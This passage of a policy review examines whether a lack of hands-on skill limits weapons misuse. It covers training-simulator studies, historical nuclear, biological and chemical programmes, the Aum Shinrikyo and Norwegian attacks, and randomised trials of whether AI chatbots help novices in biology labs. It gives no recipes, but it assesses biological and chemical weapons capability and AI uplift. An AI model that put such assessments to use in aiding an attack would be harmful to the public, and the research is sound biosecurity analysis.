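Watching an expert is probably the most common form of rehearsal without equipment. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 people that tested whether watching teaches as much as viewers think. In three of them, people watched a short video, either once or twenty times in a row, of someone hitting the bullseye in darts, doing the moonwalk, or playing a computer game that required tracing a maze with reversed controls. The researchers compared people's predictions with the result of a single real attempt.

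| Task | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts (points out of 100) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (rating out of 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (per cent) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

Repeated watching significantly raised expectations in all three experiments but never significantly changed performance. In the darts experiment, one group predicted and another threw. In the other two, the same people did both, and even those who knew that strangers would rate their moonwalk on video became more confident.

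In another experiment, people who spent a minute with written instructions for pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes were no more confident than people who saw the instructions for five seconds. A minute of video did make people more confident, but in a further experiment repeated viewing had no significant effect when the researchers cropped the performer out of the picture. Kardas and O'Brien conclude that viewers gain confidence from seeing which steps to take but don't account for how those steps feel to perform.

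Their last experiment supports this. Visitors to a Chicago museum watched a juggler twenty times and rated how much they had learned. Then some of them held the juggling pins for a minute without throwing them, and their ratings fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale. Ratings hardly changed among those who instead read the pins' exact weight and dimensions, or wrote out how the juggler did it.

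These studies tested people's first attempts after they had watched one clip repeatedly, which is a poor way to teach a skill. Kardas and O'Brien accept that heavy viewers might learn faster once they start practising. A simulator also lets learners act and see the result, which a video does not. But like a video, a simulator without touch shows people what to do without letting them feel what it is like to do it, and that gap seems to cause the illusion.

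Trainees' opinions are a bad way to choose a simulator. Korteling and colleagues cite a 1998 meta-analysis that found people's ratings of their training correlate only weakly with how well they later do the job.

### Training for danger

Laboratory safety is a fair test of the hazard row in the table, since much of it consists of recognising known dangers and following known rules. In *Motivational and Cognitive Benefits of Training in Immersive Virtual Reality*, Makransky, Borre‐Gude and Mayer found that engineering students scored equally on a quiz whether they had trained with a headset, a desktop simulation or a manual. But on two practical tests in a physical laboratory, the headset group beat the manual group, with medium effect sizes of 0.54 and 0.57. The desktop group beat the manual group on only one of the two tests, with an effect size of 0.63.

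The headset group also gained more confidence than the manual group, so confidence and performance rose together in this trial. Because the trial compared the headset with a manual, it doesn't show how the headset would compare with a supervised laboratory drill.

*Enhancing safety-critical procedural training for battery energy storage systems*, a 2026 construction study by Wang and Messner, found that virtual reality improved some outcomes but was "not a standalone solution for full procedural mastery". They recommend that the software explain the reason for each safety step. Someone who has learned only the steps may not know what to do when one is impossible. Many industrial programmes have less evidence behind them. *From knowledge to action* (2025), on training for work in confined spaces, notes a lack of systematic evaluation, although industrial researchers have widely adopted such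 software.

Emergency training such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) combines a simple sequence with physical effort, because the rescuer must press hard and fast on the chest of somebody whose heart has stopped. *Effectiveness of virtual and augmented reality for cardiopulmonary resuscitation training* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pooled nine randomised trials with 855 people and found no significant difference from face-to-face training in compression rate, compression depth or overall scores.

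They describe virtual training as equally effective as traditional training, but their data on depth do not support a claim that strong. Virtual trainees pressed an estimated 0.66 millimetres less deeply, but the data were compatible with anything from 6.3 millimetres shallower to 5 millimetres deeper. That interval is wider than the whole range guidelines recommend, 50 to 60 millimetres. Results also varied widely between trials.

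Most of the nine trials also kept the physical practice. In six of them, the virtual group pressed on a training dummy as well. The largest of the other three took place at a Dutch music festival and had 352 participants. According to Radboud University's *Randomized trial at music festival shows potential of VR for CPR training* (2019), the virtual group pressed on a pillow while a phone app measured how fast they were going. The app gave only instructions for depth, so learners got no feedback on whether they were pressing hard enough, and a pillow doesn't resist like a chest.

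*Use of augmented and virtual reality in resuscitation training*, a separate review, found signs that virtual training is weaker at teaching compression depth, as one would expect. Of four studies that measured depth, two favoured ordinary training and two found no difference. In both studies that checked whether people pressed to the recommended depth, those without virtual training did significantly better. Results for speed were more mixed. This roughly matches the division between sequence and force in the baking table, although a pressure sensor could presumably close much of the gap.

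Virtual training might help most with refreshing CPR skills. Sun and colleagues note that these skills deteriorate within three to six months of a first course. A trial in *Different Delivery Modalities of Virtual Reality Training in Emergency Medicine* found that monthly virtual sessions for five months produced better individual scores than two sessions within three months. Few volunteers would attend a class every month, but more might train that often with a headset.

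Trainees can also misjudge this sort of training. In *Chest compressions quality during sudden cardiac arrest scenario performed in virtual reality* (Jaskiewicz, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2020), 91 medical students did CPR both in an ordinary scenario and in a headset. Among those who began with the headset, the typical student let the chest fully rise after 37 per cent of compressions in virtual reality and 97 per cent in the ordinary scenario. Practice may explain some of that gap, because the ordinary attempt came second. Even so, 97.8 per cent of the students thought virtual reality was the more effective way to train.

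None of this measures what people do when they are frightened. Festival-goers pressing on a pillow know that nobody is dying, and researchers can't ethically put untrained people in danger to see how they cope. Sun and colleagues call for studies of CPR in real emergencies. Korteling and colleagues describe a method for cases where a proper control group would be unsafe, as with pilots learning forced landings. Researchers train everyone and see whether they succeed the first time they need the skill. Without a control group, though, they can't tell whether those who succeed might have managed without the simulator.

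## How far does lack of hands-on skill hold back chemical and explosive misuse?

Researchers can't study weapon-making with the kind of experiment that flying schools run, in which one group of beginners practises, another doesn't, and the schools count who succeeds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that even publishing such a study could break national security laws or the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, so researchers often test people on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Governments also keep much of the relevant data secret. The argument about skill therefore relies heavily on historical records of who tried to make a weapon, what training they had, how long they took and whether they succeeded.

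### Copying a bomb from a description

The best-known argument that lack of hands-on skill is a strong barrier concerns nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of what bomb designers know exists only in their heads and hands. If they all died without training successors, the bomb would in an important sense be uninvented, even though the physics would still be in textbooks. Others could develop it again, but only by repeating much of the original process.

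Their main evidence is that countries took longer to copy the atomic bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. The Soviet team included some of Europe's best physicists and had Stalin's full support, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain also took longer, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

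The four years reflect more than missing skill, because the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research. The United States did not have that problem when it set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Livermore's designers were well trained and could read everything that the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written down, but their first two tests failed. Some of the failure may be due to their ambition, since they had set out to build something quite different from the Los Alamos weapons.

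The nuclear case also includes an early test of simulation. American designers relied on very large computer programs to model what a weapon would do. When Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed them, they insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement, though people whose jobs depend on their judgement might be expected to say that. Dennis gives stronger evidence, reporting that between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests checked whether the programs were reliable, rather than testing a particular weapon. He also says the laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level.

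Some evidence points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the "Nth Country Experiment", which Livermore ran in the 1960s. The laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified information, and asked them for a credible design. They produced one on paper, but nobody asked them to build it. Mackenzie and Spinardi also say their findings don't rule out somebody assembling a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for a barrier to reproducing a sophisticated weapon than for a barrier to making any weapon at all.

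Dennis's middle position fits these cases best. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge won't stop a determined programme, but will make it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. The delay is still valuable to governments because it gives them time to notice the programme and respond.

### Biological programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the most detailed case that skill is a strong barrier. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success even in the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. She and a colleague had interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from both.

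In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes how long it took weapons programmes to build expertise. One new Soviet institute recruited leading virologists who had never worked on weapons, and they spent their first five years learning how from experienced weapons scientists. The American programme started with no such experience but could draw on people from the best universities. Its veterans told her they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes a Soviet factory that took five years to make a product, despite having full written instructions and samples from another institute. Its staff could not make it until the people who had designed it came to work beside them, and their version still differed from the original.

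These are long times for capable people, but they come from states that wanted large and dependable arsenals, so we can't infer from them how long a small group with much lower standards would need. They are also based on what people remembered decades later.

In one of the interviews, a former Soviet scientist's first reaction was that terrorists could easily make a biological weapon. The interviewer then asked him to talk her through the whole process. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American scientists did the same. Polanyi's account would predict this, since skilled people don't notice most of what they rely on. The interviewer's questioning may also have contributed, because people who list every requirement of a task tend to find it harder than they first thought.

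She adds in her Georgetown article that no one person can hold all the know-how a programme needs. Some of it is personal, some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. Covert programmes, she argues, usually start with little relevant expertise and then organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that make learning harder.

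Other scholars of biological weapons agree with the general point, including Revill and Jefferson in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014). Revill's *Past as Prologue* (2017), an article on attacks by non-state groups, cites that paper and earlier work by Kathleen Vogel (2006) for the point that data is not information, and information is not knowledge.

### How much of this concerns chemistry?

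Very little of the research on hands-on skill and weapons deals with chemical weapons or explosives. MacKenzie, Spinardi and Dennis write about nuclear weapons, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Vogel, and Revill and Jefferson write about biological ones. Revill's 2017 article also covers chemical attacks, but he says the need for expertise is particularly acute in biology. None of these studies is based on interviews with people who worked in a state's chemical weapons programme.

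In the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that turning civilian experts into weapons experts is also slow in the nuclear field, taking five to ten years. But she thinks biology has a difficulty of its own because its raw material is alive. Organisms vary, they react to their surroundings and to handling, and experience with one doesn't help much with the next. She says neither nuclear nor chemical weapons have this problem.

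Her other arguments could apply to chemistry. Written procedures on any subject leave things out, and a team's shared know-how is lost when the team breaks up. The OPCW's advisers, who do write about chemistry, list tacit knowledge among the historical constraints. So the barrier probably exists in chemistry, but the studies people usually cite for it can't show how high it is.

### Days of practice or years?

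One argument that the barrier is weaker is that "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills. Jia and colleagues, SecureBio scientists who argue that hard-to-explain skills may be easy to acquire, rank ordinary biology laboratory skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques, such as measuring out small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
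| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The skills at the top of the list involve the most handwork and are the quickest to learn, while those at the bottom are mostly judgement. If that is right, somatic tacit knowledge is unlikely to be a lasting barrier, at least at this level. Jia and colleagues argue that analysts should ask which skills a dangerous outcome requires, and that the hardest skills may not be among them.

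As evidence that the basic skills are common, the scientists cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM competition each year. This shows that many people can learn, but nearly all of them had teachers, equipment and colleagues. The times in the table are also estimates based on the scientists' own experience, about 60 years combined, not measurements of beginners.

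The two sides also disagree about how skills combine. Suppose a beginner is making a wedding cake in ten stages and gets each stage right nine times out of ten. Her chance of getting the whole cake right first time is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. If she can repeat any stage that goes wrong, she will almost certainly finish, but will need more time and ingredients. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about combining many kinds of expertise resembles the first case, and Jia and colleagues' view is closer to the second. Which is more accurate depends on whether the beginner can tell that a stage has gone wrong and why, a kind of judgement that is in the slow half of SecureBio's table.

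The skill barrier also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. But machines don't always remove the need for skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi found that countries that bought key nuclear equipment still needed time to learn to run it.

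### The Norwegian attacker

Critics of the idea that lack of hands-on skill prevents misuse most often cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive for an attack in 2011. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), describes how he learned from open sources on the internet, with no scientific training. Brent and McKelvey conclude that safety assessments should stop treating tacit knowledge as a reliable barrier. They argue that what looks like tacit knowledge can be broken down into separate abilities, and that AI models can put much of the guidance for these into words. They support this with conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a biological task. These conversations show what the models can explain, but not whether a beginner could then do the work.

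The argument depends partly on how tacit knowledge is defined. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post about the RAND paper, explains that under the paper's definition, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody can express it in words. That works for weak tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to this kind of definition in general, because it treats the part of the knowledge that people can write down as the whole.

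The Norwegian case is stronger evidence than the definition because the man did the physical work as well as the reading. It shows that formal training and a teacher are not always necessary.

But he learned by working with real materials and being corrected by real results, not by virtual rehearsal. According to the blog post, he had to do more than follow written instructions, making choices that depended on his circumstances and dealing with problems as they came up. He is comparable to the people in the welding trials who practised in the workshop, so his case is not evidence about whether time on a screen could have replaced that practice. Polanyi might not have been surprised, since he thought that every learner has to find the knack by his own effort. Real practice also takes more time, space and materials than rehearsal, and any of these may give the police a chance to notice.

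We also can't tell much from a single success about how often people like him succeed. We would expect one success if three untrained people tried and one in three managed it, but also if 300 tried and one in 300 managed it. Successful attacks lead to news coverage, trials and official inquiries. Someone who gives up after a month leaves no trace, and someone the police arrest early may never show how far he would have got. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, refers to several people without formal expertise who carried out complex technical tasks. Choosing more successes would not fix the problem, because we still wouldn't know how many people tried.

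A 2016 study by Ellis and colleagues, cited by Revill, found that 76 per cent of lone-actor terrorist attacks in Europe killed nobody. This is the nearest thing to a failure rate, but it covers every type of weapon and every reason for failing, so it doesn't measure technical skill. It does suggest that the Norwegian, who killed many people, was not a typical lone attacker.

The case is also an odd one for an argument about biology, and is better evidence about explosives. According to the blog post, Brent and McKelvey say his work was easily more complex than handling cells and molecules in animal virus research. That may well be true, but if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about living material, a complicated task with predictable materials can still be easier to learn than a simple one with unpredictable materials. Brent and McKelvey stretch a finding about explosives to cover biology, much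 as her side of the debate stretches findings about biology and physics to cover chemistry.

### A recipe or a feel for it

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, has compared chemistry and biology directly. He led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The resulting report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Very few studies of non-state programmes have had such sources.

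The cult's chemical programme killed about 20 people in two attacks and made thousands ill, while its biological programme failed. Danzig attributed the difference to skill at the report's launch. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." With chemical weapons, he said, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe."

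The condition in the second quotation matters because Aum's chemists were appropriately trained. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), an assessment by the US science academies, says the cult had considerable expertise in science and chemical engineering, including chemists with advanced degrees, and a purpose-built laboratory. It calls the result remarkable because an effort on that scale would ordinarily need the backing of a state. The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* adds that the cult had a practically unlimited budget and still needed its own team of scientists and several years.

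The chemical programme shows that trained chemists with money can succeed, but not what an untrained person could do. A trained chemist can follow a recipe because years at the bench have taught her what it leaves out. Similarly, the airline pilots who qualified on a new aircraft in a simulator already knew how to fly.

Differences in expertise also complicate the comparison between the two programmes. Global Security Newswire reports that the cult's leading biologist had trained on viruses, whereas the cult was working with bacteria. Its chemists were better matched to their task. Some of the difference that Danzig attributes to the two sciences may therefore be due to the people involved. Separating the two explanations would require a group with equally suitable experts in both fields, and no such case appears in the literature here.

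Danzig's contrast still seems broadly right, since it agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about living material, and she has no reason to play down the barrier. But Aum was unusual in other ways too. Japanese police were "remarkably lax" in pursuing it, according to the study, although occasional police activity made the cult shelve its programmes several times. The cult's leaders also exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please the founder, which can deprive a group of much of the benefit of having skilled members.

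The skill barrier also depends on what an attacker wants to achieve. Revill concludes that small groups with relevant expertise can already carry out crude, low-level chemical attacks, but that sophisticated weapons with huge effects are probably beyond their reach. He quotes the chemical weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson, who observed that the practical difficulties grow as the intended effect becomes larger and more certain. The nuclear evidence follows the same pattern. A single answer for "chemical misuse" would be misleading, because lack of skill may do little to prevent a crude attack but a great deal to prevent a large one.

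### Explosives and online instruction

Terrorists have used explosives far more often than chemical weapons, so there are more cases to study. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, studied how Islamist militants prepare for attacks and whether the internet could replace training camps and practical experience. He distinguished *techne*, the abstract technical knowledge found in manuals, from *mētis*, the practical knowledge that comes from experience. He found that the internet lets militants share a lot of *techne* but is not much use for spreading *mētis*.

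Kenney thinks this is one likely reason why Al Qaeda and similar groups had not made better use of the internet for training. Militants may also have feared that the police were watching, or valued the camps for building loyalty as well as skills. Their choices are therefore only indirect evidence of whether online training would have worked.

A year after Kenney's article, the Norwegian attacker showed that a man without training could learn from online sources. This is consistent with Kenney's argument if the internet gave him *techne*, knowledge that can be written down, and real work gave him *mētis*, skill that comes from practice. On that reading, Kenney was right about what text can convey, but the limits of text don't stop someone who is prepared to get the experience himself.

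Kenney was also writing when online instruction mostly meant documents, which can't answer questions. Revill describes "remotely guided" plots, in which members of the Islamic State directed would-be attackers in Europe over the internet. These attackers were like the beginner pilot with an instructor on the radio. By 2017 their attacks had involved relatively unsophisticated weapons, and none seemed to have tried to use chemical or biological ones. This could mean that advice from a distance is a weak substitute for skill, but it could just as well mean that the organisers preferred simple weapons or had no better advice to give. Trials that put beginners in a real laboratory with an AI adviser are a more direct test.

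### Why the rarity of attacks proves little

Revill's article gives several explanations for the small number of chemical attacks besides technical difficulty, so the number alone does not prove that the work is too difficult. A weapon has to offer some advantage over the alternatives, and Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2016 that terrorists preferred conventional firearms and explosives because these were available, simple and effective. Many groups share the widespread revulsion against chemical weapons, or worry about losing supporters who do. A serious programme also needs suppliers and outside experts, which small, scattered groups tend not to have.

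*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly argues that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits and money, and would risk losing both by killing indiscriminately. It accepts that AI seems to be lowering the knowledge barrier, but treats materials and organisation as separate obstacles that may or may not weaken too.

If several things hold people back at once, removing one may change little, and the historical record doesn't show how much of the restraint came from lack of skill. A group that never wanted chemical weapons has not tested the skill barrier. But if most people who want such weapons never try because they lack the skill, the barrier is preventing attempts and the record won't show it.

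Better records of past chemical and biological incidents would help. Revill warns that existing accounts are incomplete and inconsistent, and that some are false, because accusing an enemy of using poison has long been useful propaganda. In *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026), the weapons policy specialists Arnold and Mauroni complain that hypothetical scenarios about AI have crowded out evidence about real incidents. One of the few efforts to collect that evidence is a University of Maryland database of attempts by violent non-state groups. The US government stopped funding it in 2024, and although the team still gathers data, it no longer has the resources to maintain the database.

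## Do beginners with AI advice do better in a real laboratory?

A chatbot, unlike a manual, can respond when an experiment fails, and researchers have begun to test whether this helps beginners in real laboratories. Participants handle real materials, make mistakes and ask an AI system what to do next, so these trials test advice during hands-on practice rather than virtual rehearsal.

These trials are also all in biology. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Danzig are right that working with living material takes a feel that chemistry mostly doesn't, the trials' results are at best a rough guide to chemistry. It isn't clear whether AI advice would help more in chemistry or less.

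### 153 beginners and 39 sessions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest trial, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were in biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the ordinary internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the newest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the results.

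Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus, although the only virus involved was harmless. For each task, the researchers gave them a goal and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the only training they received was in safety. They had to choose materials from a list that included things they didn't need, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

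Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before the researchers assigned the groups. The internet group could watch videos, search databases and read forums, but firewalls blocked AI tools. Neither group could message anyone or post a question. The scientists who judged the finished work did not know which group it came from. In the main analysis, the researchers counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures.

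The main measure, registered before the trial began, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
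|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive and growing (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but when the researchers counted everyone, none of the differences was statistically significant. The cell task came closest, at 68.8 per cent for the AI group against 55.3 per cent (P = 0.059). If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would turn up about 6 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for AI making people worse, would roughly double the P value.

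Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on the cell task was wider and statistically significant, with 79.7 per cent of the AI group succeeding against 62.5 per cent of the other group (P = 0.025). Leaving people out after random assignment can bias a comparison, because those who quit one group may differ from those who quit the other, but here the two groups lost nearly the same number. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. This is fair evidence that AI advice helped with one task, though testing several tasks raises the chance of a lucky result.

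More than half of the beginners in the internet group learned to keep human cells alive with no teacher and no AI. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. The result supports Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can pick up many basic laboratory skills in weeks.

Completing the whole sequence was far harder. Only people who had succeeded with the cells could produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about two people in each group would have completed all three core tasks. Four people in one group and five in the other did, so the same few people tended to succeed at both. This hints that aptitude or persistence mattered a good deal, but nine people are too few to be confident.

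### What the interval allows and rules out

The main comparison is uncertain because so few participants succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculated that the data were compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. They had expected about 19 per cent to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it, and the trial was large enough to detect a gap like that. At the success rates they saw, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

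The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for some tasks being harder and some people more able. They estimated that AI raises a beginner's success on a typical task of this sort about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

If 10 out of 100 beginners would complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 14 would complete it with AI. The interval runs from about 7, which would mean AI made success less likely, to about 26. Under the model, the probability of any benefit from AI is 85.5 per cent.

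These results suggest that mid-2025 chatbots probably didn't make beginners five or ten times more likely to succeed. But the trial doesn't rule out a doubling, and it doesn't establish any benefit either. Summarising it as "AI doesn't help" or "AI helps by 40 per cent" reduces a wide range to a single number. The range also depends on a statistical model that the researchers chose after the trial, and the estimate for a "typical" task assumes that other tasks resemble these five.

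There were clearer signs of a benefit in how far people got through the tasks. Four of the tasks were divided into 22 steps, and 21 of them had a higher completion rate in the AI group than in the internet group. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. In a model that accounted for how far each person got, the probability that AI users went further was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. AI users also started more tasks and first requested materials sooner, although they asked for the right materials about as often as the internet group.

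Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, though the AI group could choose among several models, which may have split its vote. Between weeks two and eight, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet users became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey some laboratory skills better than text does, such as judging whether cells look healthy, which fits Polanyi's point about recognition. But Kardas and O'Brien found that people who watch skilled performers overestimate how much they have learned, so a high rating for video isn't proof that it taught more. The participants could at least try what they had watched. Nobody randomised access to YouTube, so the trial can't separate how much it helped from how much people liked it.

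### How far the set-up resembles real life

Some of the conditions made the work easier than it would be for somebody working alone. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. They also split the work into separate tasks, simplified some of them, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous process. They warn against concluding that their successful participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a complete project.

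Other conditions made the work harder. Participants couldn't study between sessions or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

Most of these conditions applied to both groups, so they affect how many beginners succeed, but it's hard to say whether they widen or narrow the difference between the groups. If a chatbot helps most with obtaining materials and planning the work, the trial missed some of its benefit. If real projects fail mostly for reasons that no adviser can fix, the trial overstated how much advice matters.

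Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, thinks trials like this may underestimate what AI can do outside them. Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, he points out that a trial measures the model and its user together. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and it can take months for other developers to build good tools on top of a new model. But on the cell task, the people who exchanged the most text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed than those who exchanged the least.

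Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that wrong AI advice, as well as lack of skill, had held participants back. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, so the results reflect mid-2025 systems rather than current ones.

New trials will probably always lag behind the models. Righetti says this trial took four people more than a year of focused work, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, which he compares with an estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology test questions. He thinks such trials are limited by a shortage of people who can run them, and he would like to see one about every six months.

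### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Before anyone outside the trial knew the outcome, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each trial group would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

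| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Nearly all the forecasters overestimated the beginners, and most expected AI to help much more than it seemed to.

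The median forecast for the internet group, 12 per cent, was reasonably consistent with the result. Five of 76 people succeeded, and with numbers that small the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 15 per cent. The forecast for the AI group is harder to defend. Four of 77 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent, less than half the median forecast.

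The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate predictions. The former weapons scientists Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied also underestimated the difficulty at first, so experts may find it hard to see how much there is to learn. But the evidence from only 17 virologists is noisy, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one result.

The virologists also forecast the size of the AI effect more accurately. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise success by about a third, from 30 to 40 per cent, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate. The superforecasters' figures imply a doubling. So the virologists seem to have been further off about the beginners' ability than about how much the chatbots would help.

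Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the trial changed their views of the danger. Before the result, the median forecaster gave a 0.3 per cent chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards the median was 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. These changes were small for such a surprising result, so most respondents evidently thought that the danger also depends heavily on things other than whether beginners can do laboratory work.

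When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the experiment in which 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the internet group, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7 per cent. Few expected such a result soon. They predicted that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They made these predictions after learning that their earlier ones were too high, so they may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that AI models have tended to improve faster on test questions than most forecasters expected.

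### Ten people at Los Alamos

Before this trial, the published laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes one of them, a pilot run by Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers recruited ten of the laboratory's employees who had never worked at a bench and gave them a three-day task of making bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had internet access, and the other five had both internet access and ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024.

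Three of the five people in the ChatGPT group finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After those who had failed tried again, the totals rose to four with ChatGPT and three without. The researchers found the protein in three samples from the ChatGPT group and two from the internet group.

The result favours ChatGPT, but the numbers are tiny. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap of three to one or wider in its favour would still occur about one time in four. An expert also helped people in both groups who were stuck, so that everyone got through as much of the task as possible. This makes sense in a pilot meant to show how to run such a study, but it means the second-attempt results reflect human help as well as AI help.

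In an earlier set-up, volunteers talked to a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear, because the researchers expected beginners to prefer spoken instructions. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers also found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The later set-up with o1 seemed to solve the button problem, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Wrong instructions that look right are harder for a beginner to catch than an instruction to press a button that isn't there.

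The two trials also had opposite design problems. At Los Alamos, most of the internet group eventually managed the task, which left little room for AI to improve on their results. In Cambridge, hardly anyone in either group completed the full sequence, so there were too few successes to compare. The Los Alamos researchers recommend a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, but that works only if a good number of people can finish it with AI. Otherwise there will be too few successes to compare, as in Cambridge.

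### Larger gains on a computer

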